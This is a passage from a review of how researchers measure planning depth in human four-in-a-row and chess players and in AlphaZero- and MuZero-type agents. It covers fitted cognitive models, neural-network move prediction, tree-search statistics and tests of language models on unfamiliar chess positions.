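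- Scrambled positions had the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

They asked each language model for the best move. The table shows how GPT-5, an OpenAI model, did with minimal and with moderate reasoning.

| Positions | Legal moves, minimal | Legal moves, moderate | Average loss of legal moves, minimal | Average loss of legal moves, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 97% | 100% | 26 centipawns | 9 centipawns |
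| Similar | 79% | 100% | 292 centipawns | 70 centipawns |
| Scrambled | 35% | 88% | 537 centipawns | 186 centipawns |

Two older OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same decline from familiar to scrambled positions. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the error rates are out of date, but the method applies to any model.

Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model remembers. With each illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, GPT-5 lost about 16 times as much on scrambled positions as on familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times as much with moderate reasoning. However, the difference between the two losses shrank from roughly 800 centipawns to under 300. The ratio grew because the loss on familiar positions, already small, fell by a larger share. I think the results fit equally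 well with the view that reasoning helps a lot in new positions but doesn't make up for the lack of familiarity.

The scrambled positions also differed in ways other than familiarity. The player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and positions with a check accounted for most of the illegal moves on scrambled boards. Even without those positions, every model made more illegal moves on scrambled boards than on similar ones. Pleiss and colleagues did not test people, so they cannot tell how much of the drop in move quality any player would show on these boards.

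Van Opheusden and colleagues controlled for this better in a memory experiment by matching artificial four-in-a-row positions to human ones on the number of pieces and, roughly, on which squares were occupied. Pleiss and colleagues argue that complete matching is impossible in chess because an odd structure is part of what makes a position unfamiliar, but they propose matching the pieces and the number of legal moves in future work.

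Human players also remember positions, so chess tests of humans or AI agents should avoid well-known openings. Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games of good moves and found that positions around move 30, with about 20 pieces left, were least likely to be in the master database or to have an exact solution.

### Making the test fair to both sides

Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* separates what a system knows (competence) from what it does in a particular test (performance). A test can hide competence for trivial reasons. For example, Pleiss and colleagues limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce. On 200 of the 500 scrambled positions, the model began to reason at length, against instructions, and ran out of space. The error rate is 72% if those answers count as illegal moves and 54% if they are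 left out. The 72% figure is a fair measure of how well the model did the task as set, but a poor one of whether it knew the rules.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. Time limits show why using the same conditions for both isn't enough. In one of van Opheusden and colleagues' experiments, the participant and the computer opponent each had 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. The computer needed only a fraction of a second to choose, so only the participant was under time pressure. The interface then paused to make the computer seem to be thinking.

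A better design is to test people at several time limits and the agent at several search budgets, then compare each person with the version of the agent that plays equally well. Any remaining difference in planning depth cannot be explained by one side being stronger.

Van Opheusden and colleagues asked people to rate their winning chances by clicking one of seven buttons, whereas a network's value estimate can be any number between −1 and 1. Rounding the network's estimates to seven levels would remove the advantage of a finer scale, which has nothing to do with judgement. Asking people for their winning chances is also slightly different from asking for the game-theoretic value, because a beginner may know that a position is theoretically won and still doubt that they could win it.

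Practice is even harder to equalise. Funke and colleagues point out that people bring a lifetime of visual experience to any vision test, so a network given the same few examples is still at a disadvantage. Comparing a person and an AlphaZero-type agent after the same number of games would also be misleading. Measuring both at several stages of practice at least shows whether a conclusion depends on the amount of practice.

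One agent's failure is also weak evidence about other agents of the same type. Firestone cited the failure of several image-recognition networks to learn whether two shapes are the same as an example of a difference that survives fair testing. But Funke and colleagues trained a larger standard network that learned these problems well. Claims about AlphaZero-type agents in general therefore need tests of several agents that differ in size and training.

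### Connecting separate rating pools

Elo ratings from separate pools become comparable only if some members of each pool play each other, directly or through shared opponents.

Van Opheusden and colleagues used computer opponents to put all their players on one scale, including people who had never played each other. They started with 30 opponents, spaced evenly in strength from slightly weaker than the worst human player to slightly stronger than the best. Participants in different experiments played against these computers, and the computers also played each other in a simulated tournament. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, each pair of language models played four tournament games. Those games alone can rank the models against each other but not against people. Having the models play the same computer opponents as people could allow that comparison.

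The shared opponents must be close enough in strength to win sometimes. An agent that scores 99 out of 100 against an opponent is about 800 Elo points stronger, but a score of 100 out of 100 could result from any sufficiently large difference. A very strong agent therefore needs opponents between its own level and the human one, such as the same agent with less search. The players should also alternate who moves first, since the first player can force a win on the 4-by-9 board.

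## Estimating a human player's planning depth from recorded moves

The record of a game shows which moves a player made, but not how far the player looked ahead. To estimate this, Van Opheusden and colleagues wrote a model that plans in four-in-a-row and makes mistakes as people do. They adjusted its settings until its choices resembled a particular person's, then measured how far ahead the adjusted model looks. Players do not have to think aloud, so the method can't miss a line because a player never put it into words. However, the accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the model captures the player's planning. In their 2026 review, Kuperwajs and colleagues note that chess still has no theory that describes human planning step by step in this way.

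### How the model scores a position

The model's value function has five features. The first is closeness to the centre, which earns each piece 1/d points, where d is its distance from the middle of the board in squares. A piece next to the middle earns 2 points and a piece in a corner about 0.23. The other four are patterns: a three-in-a-row with the remaining square empty, a completed four-in-a-row and two kinds of two-in-a-row. In the connected kind, the two pieces are neighbours with enough empty squares around them to complete four. In the unconnected kind, two pieces that aren't neighbours lie on a line of four squares, and the other two are empty.

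The full formula adds two refinements to the weighted sum:

V(s) = w<sub>centre</sub> × V<sub>centre</sub>(s) + c<sub>Black</sub> × Σ w<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(s, Black) − c<sub>White</sub> × Σ w<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(s, White) + noise

V<sub>centre</sub> is Black's centre points minus White's, and f<sub>i</sub> counts how often pattern i occurs for each player. The factor c equals a constant C for the player whose turn it is and 1 for the opponent, because the player to move can win at once with a three-in-a-row or block the opponent's. The noise is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, drawn afresh for every position, so the model can assign different values to the same position.

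### How the model chooses a move

The model goes through these steps for every move:

1. With probability λ it lapses and plays a random move.
2. Otherwise, it overlooks some patterns. Each pattern at each place on the board drops out with probability δ, and the model ignores it until it has moved.
3. It takes the position at the end of the principal variation, adds the positions after every legal move and scores them with V.
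4. It prunes, which means that it discards every move whose score is worse than the best one's by more than a threshold θ.
5. It passes the remaining values up the tree by minimax backup, which may change the principal variation.
6. It stops with probability γ. Otherwise it returns to step 3, unless it has already worked out the result for certain.
7. It plays the move with the best value.

Computer scientists call this best-first search, because each round extends the line that currently looks best. Each player has ten settings, made up of five weights plus C, λ, δ, θ and γ. The size of the noise is not a separate setting, because doubling it would have the same effect as halving the weights and the threshold.

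In the first round of search on the two-move tree, the model scores the position after A at 2.3 and the position after B at 1.8. If θ is below 0.5, the model discards B immediately. In the second round it finds White's strong reply and lowers A's value to 0.3, but it still plays A because no other move is left. If θ is 1, the model keeps B, which has the higher value after the second round. The same threshold also discards White's weak replies, worth 4.8 and 5.2. This saves work without making the choice of move worse, because White would never choose those replies.

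The model can also choose A for other reasons. It may stop after the first round, which happens with probability γ. It may overlook the pattern that makes White's reply strong, so the reply looks harmless. Noise can instead favor B. If A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.8 before noise, B starts with the higher score about 36% of the time. A single choice of A therefore doesn't show whether the player stopped early, pruned too much or missed a pattern, so the researchers need many moves from each player.

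Overlooked patterns also explain the worst blunders. The model prunes moves before checking whether they win the game, so it can discard a winning move if it has overlooked the completed line. People in the experiments likewise missed chances to make four-in-a-row immediately or to stop an opponent from doing so.

### Fitting the model to one player

Fitting the model to a player means finding the settings under which it would have been most likely to make the player's moves. This requires the probability p that the model makes a given move in a given position. Nobody can calculate p directly, because it depends on every possible combination of overlooked patterns, noise and stopping times, so researchers can only run the model and see which moves it makes.

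An obvious method is to run the model 100 times and count how often it makes the player's move. But if it never does, the estimate of p is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A single odd move would then rule out the settings altogether. Inverse binomial sampling avoids this by running the model until it makes the player's move, however long that takes. If this happens on run K, the estimate is

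log p ≈ −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

or 0 if the first run matches. If the fourth run matches, for example, the estimate is −1.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.16. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many repetitions equals log p exactly. The sum over all the player's moves gives a score for the settings.

The next task is to find the settings with the best score. The slope of the score can't be computed, so methods that follow it uphill don't work. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) used Bayesian adaptive direct search, which tries settings around the best ones found so far. It uses their scores to estimate statistically how the score varies nearby, and uses that estimate to help choose which settings to try next. In their methods, van Opheusden and colleagues name another optimiser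 that needs no slopes, multilevel coordinate search. Fitting one player took about an hour on 20 processor cores.

### From settings to planning depth

Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated a player's planning depth by running the model fitted to that player's moves. The model chose a move ten times in each of the 5,482 probe positions, and they averaged the length of the principal variation. Because every fitted model is run on the same positions, a player does not get a higher depth just for having played complicated games. The estimate depends mostly on the stopping probability γ (correlation −0.87) and a little on the pruning threshold θ (−0.21).

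Two other measures come from the same fit. The feature drop rate is δ, the probability of overlooking a pattern. To compute value quality, the researchers first map V to the range from −1 to 1 with tanh(V/20). The result depends only on the weights and on C. Together, the three measures account for 56.7% of the variance in playing strength.

The usual way to check such estimates is to simulate players with known settings and see whether the fitting procedure recovers them. Van Opheusden and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation. Instead, they fitted the same moves twice and compared the results, and they compared each person's settings across sessions. The three measures were more reliable than the ten separate settings. These checks show that the procedure gives consistent estimates, but the estimates could still all be too high or too low.

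### Checking the model against people

In their first experiment, Van Opheusden and colleagues recorded about 137 moves from each of 40 people. They fitted the model to four fifths of a person's moves, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every move once. The model's accuracy of 40.8% therefore isn't inflated by fitting its ten settings to the same moves it predicts.

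The researchers also compared the model with 22 alternatives. Some lacked a part, such as one of the patterns, pruning or the whole look-ahead. Some replaced a part, for example by searching every branch to the same depth or by using Monte Carlo tree search with simulated games. Others had extra parts. Predicting human moves required a value function based on patterns, a tree search and some way of overlooking things. They chose their main model as a simple representative of the models with all three, so the comparison supports those ingredients more strongly than it supports the particular rules for pruning or stopping.

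Look-ahead made the most difference in positions with several reasonable moves that need calculation to tell apart. In one of them, the version without look-ahead prefers a move that loses, while the full model prefers one that draws, but only through a forced sequence of ten moves.

A harder test is to fit the model to a person's games and then predict what that person does in other tasks. Another 40 people played against computer opponents, then chose between two candidate moves in a series of positions and rated their winning chances in others. The model predicted 58.6% of the choices, against 50% for guessing, and its predicted ratings correlated at 0.38 with the actual ones. These figures are modest, although the researchers had deliberately picked positions that were hard to predict.

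In a Turing test, 30 people who knew the game watched short videos and judged whether two humans or two copies of the model were playing. The judges were right 55.4% of the time, and for 63 of the 180 videos, most of them gave the wrong answer. But the videos averaged only about nine moves, and all began from positions that had arisen in human games. Accuracy rose by about a third of a percentage point with each additional move in a video. The test shows that the model makes few moves that look strange, which is easier than playing like a particular person for a whole game.

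Response times and eye movements offer more direct evidence of search. With an added rule that stops the model's search once further thinking is unlikely to change the decision, the size of the search tree predicted how long people took, with an average correlation of 0.35. Ten people played while a camera tracked where they looked. The squares the model visited during its search resembled the squares they looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54. This link was strongest for squares the model considered one ply ahead but remained detectable up to seven plies.

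The eye tracking also supported the idea that people overlook patterns. The researchers examined positions where a version of the model that overlooks nothing gave the player's actual move a low probability. In most of their examples, the player had never looked at the square that this version preferred.

### What changed with practice

Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions, with at most two days between sessions. The researchers fitted the model separately to each person's moves in each session. Another 30 people played under time limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. The third data set came from a mobile app by the company Peak, whose users played a decorated version of the game in their free time. From more than 1.2 million users, the researchers randomly chose 1,000 who had played at least 100 games, and fitted the model to blocks of 20 games.

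Each change below is the slope of its fitted line multiplied by the range the experiment covered, except the laboratory gain in playing strength, which van Opheusden and colleagues report directly.

| | Five sessions in the laboratory | From 5 to 20 seconds a move | First 100 games on the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | Up about 90 Elo | No reliable change | Up about 90 Elo |
| Planning depth | Up about 1 ply | Up about 0.6 ply | Up about 0.9 ply |
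| Feature drop rate | Down about 5 percentage points | Up about 4 percentage points | Down about 2 percentage points |
| Value quality | Down about 0.03 | No reliable change | Up about 0.05 |

Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points of the laboratory gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked patterns, with a loss of about 7 from slightly worse value quality. These add up to about 75 points, and the remaining 15 are well within the total's uncertainty (±26). Players moved slightly faster in later sessions, so they did not plan deeper by taking more time.

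*Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, relates it to the old dispute between pattern recognition and look-ahead search, and reports that players search deeper as their skill improves. The model supports this, but it also indicates that fewer oversights contributed at least as much to their improvement. Similarly, across players, playing strength had a correlation of 0.62 with planning depth, −0.73 with the feature drop rate (the model's measure of oversights) and only 0.11 with value quality.

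These results don't establish that judgement hardly matters, because the model has only five features and can't measure a player's understanding of anything else. The laboratory players may also have started close to the best value quality they could reach with these features, at 0.53 in the first session. The app users started at 0.48 and improved, which fits that explanation. However, app users who play 100 games are probably keener than the average user and may learn differently.

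#### More time, but no stronger play

The experiment with time limits tested the depth measure. If planning depth reflects how much a person calculates, more time should increase it, and it did. However, the players did not win more. Under the model, this is because they overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search.

It is not obvious why people would overlook more when they have more time, and van Opheusden and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for greater depth without better results. Their checks found little confusion between the measures of depth and oversights, but a fitting error that raised both would produce the same pattern. Players also used, on average, only a fraction of their available time, so the three time limits differed less in practice than their stated lengths suggest.

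#### Remembering the board

The last experiment tested whether practised players also see the board differently. Nineteen people from the learning experiment and 19 newcomers each rebuilt 96 positions from memory, half from real games and half artificial, after looking at each one for ten seconds. The practised players missed fewer pieces and gave fewer pieces the wrong colour, though they added slightly more pieces that had not been there. In one position with a three-in-a-row, 84.2% of them rebuilt it correctly, compared with 42.1% of the newcomers.

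The practised players took about 2.7 seconds longer per position, which could explain some of their advantage. Van Opheusden and colleagues answer that the practised players rebuilt the patterns that matter in the game more accurately than the newcomers even in the same amount of time. The newcomers had never played, and the researchers told them only that they would memorise squares and circles, so the experiment does not compare strong players with weak ones.

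The researchers suggest that practice makes patterns easier to see, which lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time and look further ahead. If this is right, recognition is one cause of deeper search, and the chess dispute treated two parts of the same process as alternatives. But the memory experiment did not measure how fast players evaluate positions, so this link is still a hypothesis.

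### Do people really look four to six plies ahead?

The model matches individual players best when its planning depth is between four and six plies. Players report looking less far ahead, and earlier studies of other tasks also found shallower planning.

The difference comes partly from what is counted as planning depth. The model's noise adds up along each line of play, so its estimates become less certain the further ahead it looks. Its plan is fairly definite for the next few moves and loose after that. A player who says "I look two or three moves ahead" may be describing only the definite part.

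A more serious problem is that the model stops searching at random, often long after it has settled on a move, whereas people tend to stop when further thought is unlikely to change their decision. When van Opheusden and colleagues made the model stop in this way, the estimated depth fell. How far it falls depends on how sure the model must be before it stops. We can't infer this from recorded moves, because a player who stops as soon as the decision is clear will play the same move as one who keeps calculating without changing their mind. The increase in depth with practice held across a range of stopping rules, so that finding is much more secure than the estimate of four to six plies.

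The depth estimate also depends on the model's value function. Suppose a player learns to recognise at a glance a shape that leads to two threats at once, and the model has no feature for it. The model can find the same move only by searching until one of the threats becomes a four-in-a-row, so the best fit will have a smaller γ and a greater depth. The player would then appear to plan further ahead when they had actually learned to judge positions better.

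Van Opheusden and colleagues considered this objection. They found that the fit does not confuse planning depth with the weights of features already in the model. They also tried adding a set of three-piece patterns, and in every version where they could test it, stronger players still had greater planning depth. They concede that nobody can rule out features that they did not think of. Still, given their evidence, anyone who prefers the other explanation now has to name a feature that removes the effect.

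Using a single depth per player also assumes that γ is the same in every position. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes gem-collecting puzzles that require between one and eight steps of planning. At each level of difficulty, the planner that best matched people's first attempts looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required. If four-in-a-row players adapt in the same way, their average depth over the probe positions reflects the positions as much as the players.

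These doubts matter most when researchers compare different groups. In *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning*, Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues fitted a model to the four-in-a-row games of people aged 8 to 25. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* applies van Opheusden and colleagues' model to people with damage to part of the front of the brain. If both groups plan roughly as the model assumes, errors in the absolute depth estimates may cancel out. If one group uses different features or stops searching for different reasons, this can appear as a difference in planning depth.

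### Using neural networks to find what the model misses

A model that predicts 40.8% of moves may be close to the best possible, since people are inconsistent, or it may be missing something important. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma tried to find out which by training neural networks to predict human moves directly, with no assumptions about how people think. They had 82.8 million moves from the mobile app and held back 5% of the games for the final test.

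Researchers trained 25 networks of increasing size until larger ones stopped performing better. The largest predicted 41.71% of moves in the test games, against 34.88% for van Opheusden and colleagues' model. That model did worse here than in the laboratory, partly because the researchers fitted one group of settings to all users instead of one for each person. The comparison is still fair because the network did not know who was playing either.

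Looking at the model's wrong predictions would not have been much use. Most positions after the opening occurred only once in the data, so a wrong prediction might mean only that one person made a careless move. The network, which had learned from many similar positions, gave a better idea of what people usually do. Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore looked for positions where the network and the model gave very different probabilities to the moves, and sorted them by hand. They found three differences and added a correction to the model for each:

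- App users often opened in a corner, especially the upper left one, although this has no strategic benefit. Adding a preference for corners improved predictions very slightly.
- The model often failed to block an immediate threat that people did block. It scored an attacking move near the centre so highly that it pruned the blocking move and never found out that the attack would lose. An extra weight for immediate threats fixed this and brought the largest improvement.
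- People sometimes built or blocked lines near the edge that had no room for four pieces. Adding these "phantom" patterns brought no further improvement.

The second correction shows how pruning and evaluation can combine to produce a mistake that neither would produce alone, just as B disappears from the two-move tree when θ is too low. But it closed only about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network. The original model's log probabilities for the players' moves were on average 0.300 lower than the network's, and the correction reduced that difference by 0.031. Kuperwajs and colleagues fitted the app users as a group, so their results also don't show how much the correction would change the estimated planning depth of individual players.

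People do not always notice threats, though. In *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, participants had to find a winning move in the endgames of similar games, and could first try out moves on a practice board. They tried only a limited number of moves, even when the problems became far more complex. They also focused on winning lines that their own last move had opened up, so they missed the opponent's winning moves. The two findings are compatible if people usually see a threat that is already on the board but miss one that arises only in an imagined line. In that case, a model that searches both players' moves with equal care overestimates how well people anticipate the opponent's replies.

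#### Predicting moves from a player's history

The networks of Kuperwajs and colleagues received only the current board as input. *Learning how Humans Learn to Play Board Games with GPT-4IAR* describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that also receives the player's earlier boards, moves and response times. It learned from about 10 million games on the same app. With the current board alone, it predicted about 41% of moves, roughly the same as the earlier network. With up to 93 earlier turns, which cover about a dozen games, it predicted 48.08%. Accuracy was still rising with the longest histories, so the limit on predicting moves may be higher than this.

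The network may be using the history to infer how strong a player is, to recognise a habit such as always opening in the same corner, or to pick up a plan that the player is still carrying out. The last possibility would affect estimates of planning depth, because van Opheusden and colleagues' model starts a new search at every move. A person playing the third move of a four-move plan they have already worked out needs no new search, but the model has to find the move again and may need considerable depth to do so. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and fitting the model to each person already captures some of the first two.

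Response times are harder to predict. With response times split into 20 equal-sized groups, the transformer chose the right group 14.69% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This still leaves most of the variation in response times unexplained.

### People who have never played the game before

In van Opheusden and colleagues' study, players already had an estimated depth of about five plies in their first session. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, reached a very different conclusion about beginners. They invented 121 games by varying the board size, the number of pieces in a row and other rules of games like tic-tac-toe. In one, the first player to get three in a row loses. They had 302 people play each other, with each person playing a new game only once.

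Their model of a beginner, the Intuitive Gamer, is myopic. It scores a move by how much it helps the player towards the goal and hinders the opponent, then chooses partly at random, with better moves more likely. Anyone could construct this value function from the rules. Collins and colleagues compared the Intuitive Gamer with random play and with the Expert Gamer, a model adapted from the four-in-a-row work, which has a more elaborate value function and searches about five plies deep.

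The Intuitive Gamer predicted people's 9,892 moves much better than the Expert Gamer, assigning the played move about 1.7 times as much probability on average. In a mixture of the three models, it accounted for more than half of the moves for 243 of the 302 players. The Expert Gamer often favoured a few strong moves that look odd to a beginner. When deep search showed that a position was lost, it spread its probability over many squares because no move could save the game, but people still played sensible moves.

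The same pattern appeared when another 238 people read the rules of new games and estimated, before any moves were made, how likely the first player was to win. Simulated games between two Intuitive Gamers explained 81% of the variance in these estimates, nearly all that any model could explain given how much people disagreed. Simulations with the Expert Gamer explained 65%. Simulating about six games per person best matched the spread of people's answers.

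The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the estimate of five plies for beginners. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted their model to at least half an hour of play, so even their first session included practice, whereas Collins and colleagues stopped after a single game. The Expert Gamer also differs from the Intuitive Gamer in both its value function and its depth, so depth alone does not explain its poor predictions. Because the Intuitive Gamer's one-ply evaluation rewards hindering the opponent, it includes information that a pure search would find only by examining the opponent's reply.

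Depth also seemed to depend on the stage of the game. In an exploratory analysis, Collins and colleagues found that their one-ply model was best in the early and middle stages, but deeper versions did about as well towards the end. They suggest that people may be more motivated by then, or may find it easier to think ahead when fewer legal moves remain. Fitting both models to the same people, from their first game to their hundredth, would show whether players begin to look five plies ahead within half an hour or whether the two models describe the same beginners differently.

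## Measuring how deep an agent's tree search goes

Measuring planning depth in an AlphaZero-type agent looks much easier than estimating it for a person, because the program can save its whole search tree and researchers can count the plies directly. They still have to decide which plies to count and work out what made the tree deep, and both depend on the rule the search uses to choose its next move.

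### The rule that shapes the tree

Every pass of the search starts at the root. At each position already in the tree, it follows the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the passes that have taken move a, and P(a) is the probability that the policy gives to a. N is the number of earlier passes that continued from this position, and N(a) is the number that took move a. The factor c sets how much the policy matters compared with the values. Schrittwieser and colleagues use c = 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652), which stays near 1.25 for a few hundred passes and reaches about 3 after 100,000.

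Everything after Q(a) is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves the policy favours and shrinks each time the search takes the move. It grows slowly while the search takes other moves, so the search eventually tries even unlikely moves. The table shows an invented position after 100 passes, with values from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | Policy probability | Passes so far | Average value | Bonus | Score |
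|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.25 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The search chooses move A on its next pass. Move D has a large bonus but no value yet, and an untried move would currently need a policy probability above about 5% to overtake A.

The starting value a program gives untried moves affects how deep its search goes. Schrittwieser and colleagues start every untried move at 0 and assume a scale from 0 to 1 for board games, so an untried move counts as a loss until the search has looked at it. On a scale from −1 to +1, the same starting value means a draw. A's average would then be 0.10 and its score about 0.21, while D would still score 0.50, so the next pass would take D. A program using this scale would build a broader and shallower tree from the same network. Anyone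 comparing depth between two agents should therefore check how each program scores untried moves.

### Deeper trees from the same number of searches

Zheng, Lin, Topping and Ma (2022) measured search depth in 497 AlphaZero-type agents that played four-in-a-row, taken from 13 training runs. For each agent, they measured the length of the deepest branch in its tree at every probe position and averaged these lengths. Lin gave a later account in chapter 5 of a 2025 thesis.

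Search depth rose during training, although the number of searches per move stayed fixed at 100. The policy came to assign most of its probability to a few moves, so the searches were divided among fewer branches and each branch could grow longer.

A search can go much deeper with the same number of evaluations if it considers fewer moves at each position. Suppose it evaluates 100 positions beyond the root, finishing each ply before starting the next. If it considers 30 moves at each position, it uses 30 evaluations on ply 1 and the other 70 on ply 2. If it considers only 3 moves, it uses 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 evaluations on plies 1 to 3 and the other 61 on ply 4.

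| Moves considered at each position | Deepest branch after 100 evaluations | Average depth of the evaluated positions | Evaluations needed to reach ply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 plies | 1.7 plies | 27,931 |
| 10 | 2 plies | 1.9 plies | 1,111 |
| 3 | 4 plies | 3.5 plies | 40 |
| 2 | 6 plies | 4.9 plies | 15 |

The agent that considers 30 moves would need about 700 times as many evaluations to look as far ahead as the agent that considers 3. Real trees are much less even, because the search returns mostly to moves with good values. Better value estimates can therefore also deepen a tree, by steering the search away from bad moves sooner.

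Tree depth measures how sharply the search was focused. It does not show that the policy is good, because a network that confidently favoured the wrong moves would also build long, narrow trees, made up of moves that no sensible opponent would play. Policy quality, the correlation between the policy and the one that the game-theoretic values imply, measures whether the search was focused on the right moves.

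#### More searches or better-aimed searches

People's estimated planning depth also rises with practice, but in the human model this is mainly because the search runs longer. Collins and colleagues put the average search at 636 rounds, or a depth of about five plies. A practised person therefore resembles a model that searches more, whereas a trained agent directs a fixed number of searches better.

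Part of this contrast comes from how researchers set up the two measurements. Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of searches, so an agent's tree could become deeper only by becoming narrower. The human model, however, has no learned policy and scores every legal move before discarding any. It can narrow its search only through the pruning threshold θ, which has a much weaker relationship with estimated depth than the stopping probability γ does.

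Gobet's masters considered only about half as many base moves as his class A players, which suggests that practice may teach people to ignore bad moves without considering them. The model has no direct way to represent this, so it may appear in the fit as a longer search. Researchers could test this by adding a policy to the human model, using the network that Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma trained to predict human moves, and checking whether practice still appears as more rounds of search.

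### What an extra ply is worth

Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of searches. More searches gave deeper trees and stronger play, but each additional ply added less Elo as the trees got deeper.

Braun's chess experiment shows a similar decline, with gains of 469, 189 and then 137 Elo points for successive tenfold increases beyond 100 searches. Braun did not measure plies, but the even tree gives a rough conversion. If the search considers three moves at each position, each tenfold increase adds log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 plies. An extra ply would then be worth about 224 points at first, then 90, then 65. The number of plies is a guess, but the gain per ply declines as long as each tenfold increase adds the same number.

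The extra searches add depth, but they also examine more alternatives near the root and make the averages more reliable. An experiment that changes only the number of searches therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from looking further ahead.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated these effects better by limiting depth directly. The researchers tested MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, on eight tasks that included Atari games, simulated robots, the puzzle game Sokoban and Go on a 9-by-9 board. In one experiment, they kept the number of searches during training the same but limited every branch to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or set no limit. They then measured how well the trained policy played without search.

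Limiting the tree's depth made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees helped overall in Sokoban and Go, but even there, agents trained with two-step trees learned reasonable policies. In a small version of Pac-Man, deeper trees hurt performance. The experiment tests what an agent can learn from shallow search, not whether two steps are enough to choose a move in a difficult position.

Another experiment addressed when search matters. Hamrick and colleagues set the score of a random policy at 0% and the score of the full agent at 100%, and turned on search for one purpose at a time:

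| What the agent used deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one step of look-ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Improving the policy in training | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves in training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing moves after training | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, when it gave the policy better moves to copy and led the agent into more useful situations. Search after training helped a lot in only two tasks, playing 9-by-9 Go and getting a simulated robot to swing itself upright. In the other tasks, the depth of the finished agent's tree hardly affected its play.

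Search can even make play worse. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, in a test that excluded Go, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual budget. Performance collapsed with breadth-first search, which works through all the moves at each step without regard to the policy. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, five steps of this search try every action once, but choosing the action with the highest value was still much worse than following the policy. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value estimates are least reliable for moves the policy rarely plays, because the agent has seldom seen what follows them. A concentrated policy therefore both deepens the tree and keeps the search among positions that the network can evaluate.

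Search during play seems to help most in board games. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to predict only five moves ahead, with about a tenth of a second of search per move. In Go, the trained agent kept getting stronger with up to 100 times as much search, and it matched a program that knew the rules. Braun's chess network also gained a great deal from search during play. Four-in-a-row is similar, at least in the range that Zheng and colleagues tested, so search depth is worth measuring there.

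### Why the human and agent figures don't line up

An agent and a person may look different distances ahead even if the method of Zheng and colleagues gives the agent a depth of five plies and the method of van Opheusden and colleagues gives the person a depth of five.

The human figure is the length of the principal variation, while the agent figure is the length of the deepest branch, even if the search now rates another branch higher. Once the search of the two-move tree has switched from A to B, the deepest branch has two plies but the principal variation has only one. The principal variation can never be longer than the deepest branch, so this difference tends to make agents appear to search deeper than people.

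The human figure is also inferred from a fitted model, so the doubts about missing features and stopping rules apply to it. The agent figure comes from the real tree and has no such error, but it includes every branch the search visited, even those that did not influence the move.

One search by the agent evaluates one new position, while one round in the human model evaluates the positions after every legal move. With 20 empty squares, 636 rounds would come to about 12,000 evaluations, compared with the agent's 100. The rounds are a way to reproduce people's choices, not a count of the positions a person consciously examines, so comparing them with an agent's search budget would be a mistake.

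Search depth is also hard to compare near the end of the game. AlphaZero stops a branch when somebody wins or the board is full, so an agent that immediately finds a winning move may have a very shallow tree. MuZero's search can continue past the end of the game because it does not treat finished positions differently from others. With four empty squares left, an AlphaZero tree is at most four plies deep, but a MuZero tree can be deeper. Reporting depth separately for each number of empty squares would show both effects, which an average over all probe positions hides.

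Researchers can easily fix the mismatch in branches by calculating the lengths of both the principal variation and the deepest branch for each player. For an agent, they can find the principal variation by following the most visited move from the root, then the most visited reply, and so on until the line ends. For a person, they can take both lengths from the fitted model. The numbers would still not be fully comparable, because the agent's tree is observed and the person's is inferred.

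A measure closer to what matters for the decision would be the smallest depth limit at which the agent settles on its final move. Researchers could find it by repeating the search with branches limited to one ply, then two, and so on. An agent that searched one branch to ten plies but would have made the same choice after two would get a depth of two. This resembles the rule by which people stop thinking when more thought is unlikely to change their decision.

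### Fitting the human model to an agent's moves

A more complete remedy is to treat the agent as if it were a person. Researchers would ignore its tree, fit the human model to its moves, and calculate planning depth from the fitted model in the usual way. Human and agent would then have the same measure, with the same assumptions behind it. Before trusting the result, researchers would need to check the method on agents whose depth they already know:

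1. Build several agents that search every branch to a fixed depth, for example 1, 2, 4 and 6 plies, with the same value function.
2. Have them play the computer opponents that the human participants played.
3. Fit the human model to each agent's moves and calculate its planning depth on the usual probe positions.
4. Compare the estimates with the true depths.

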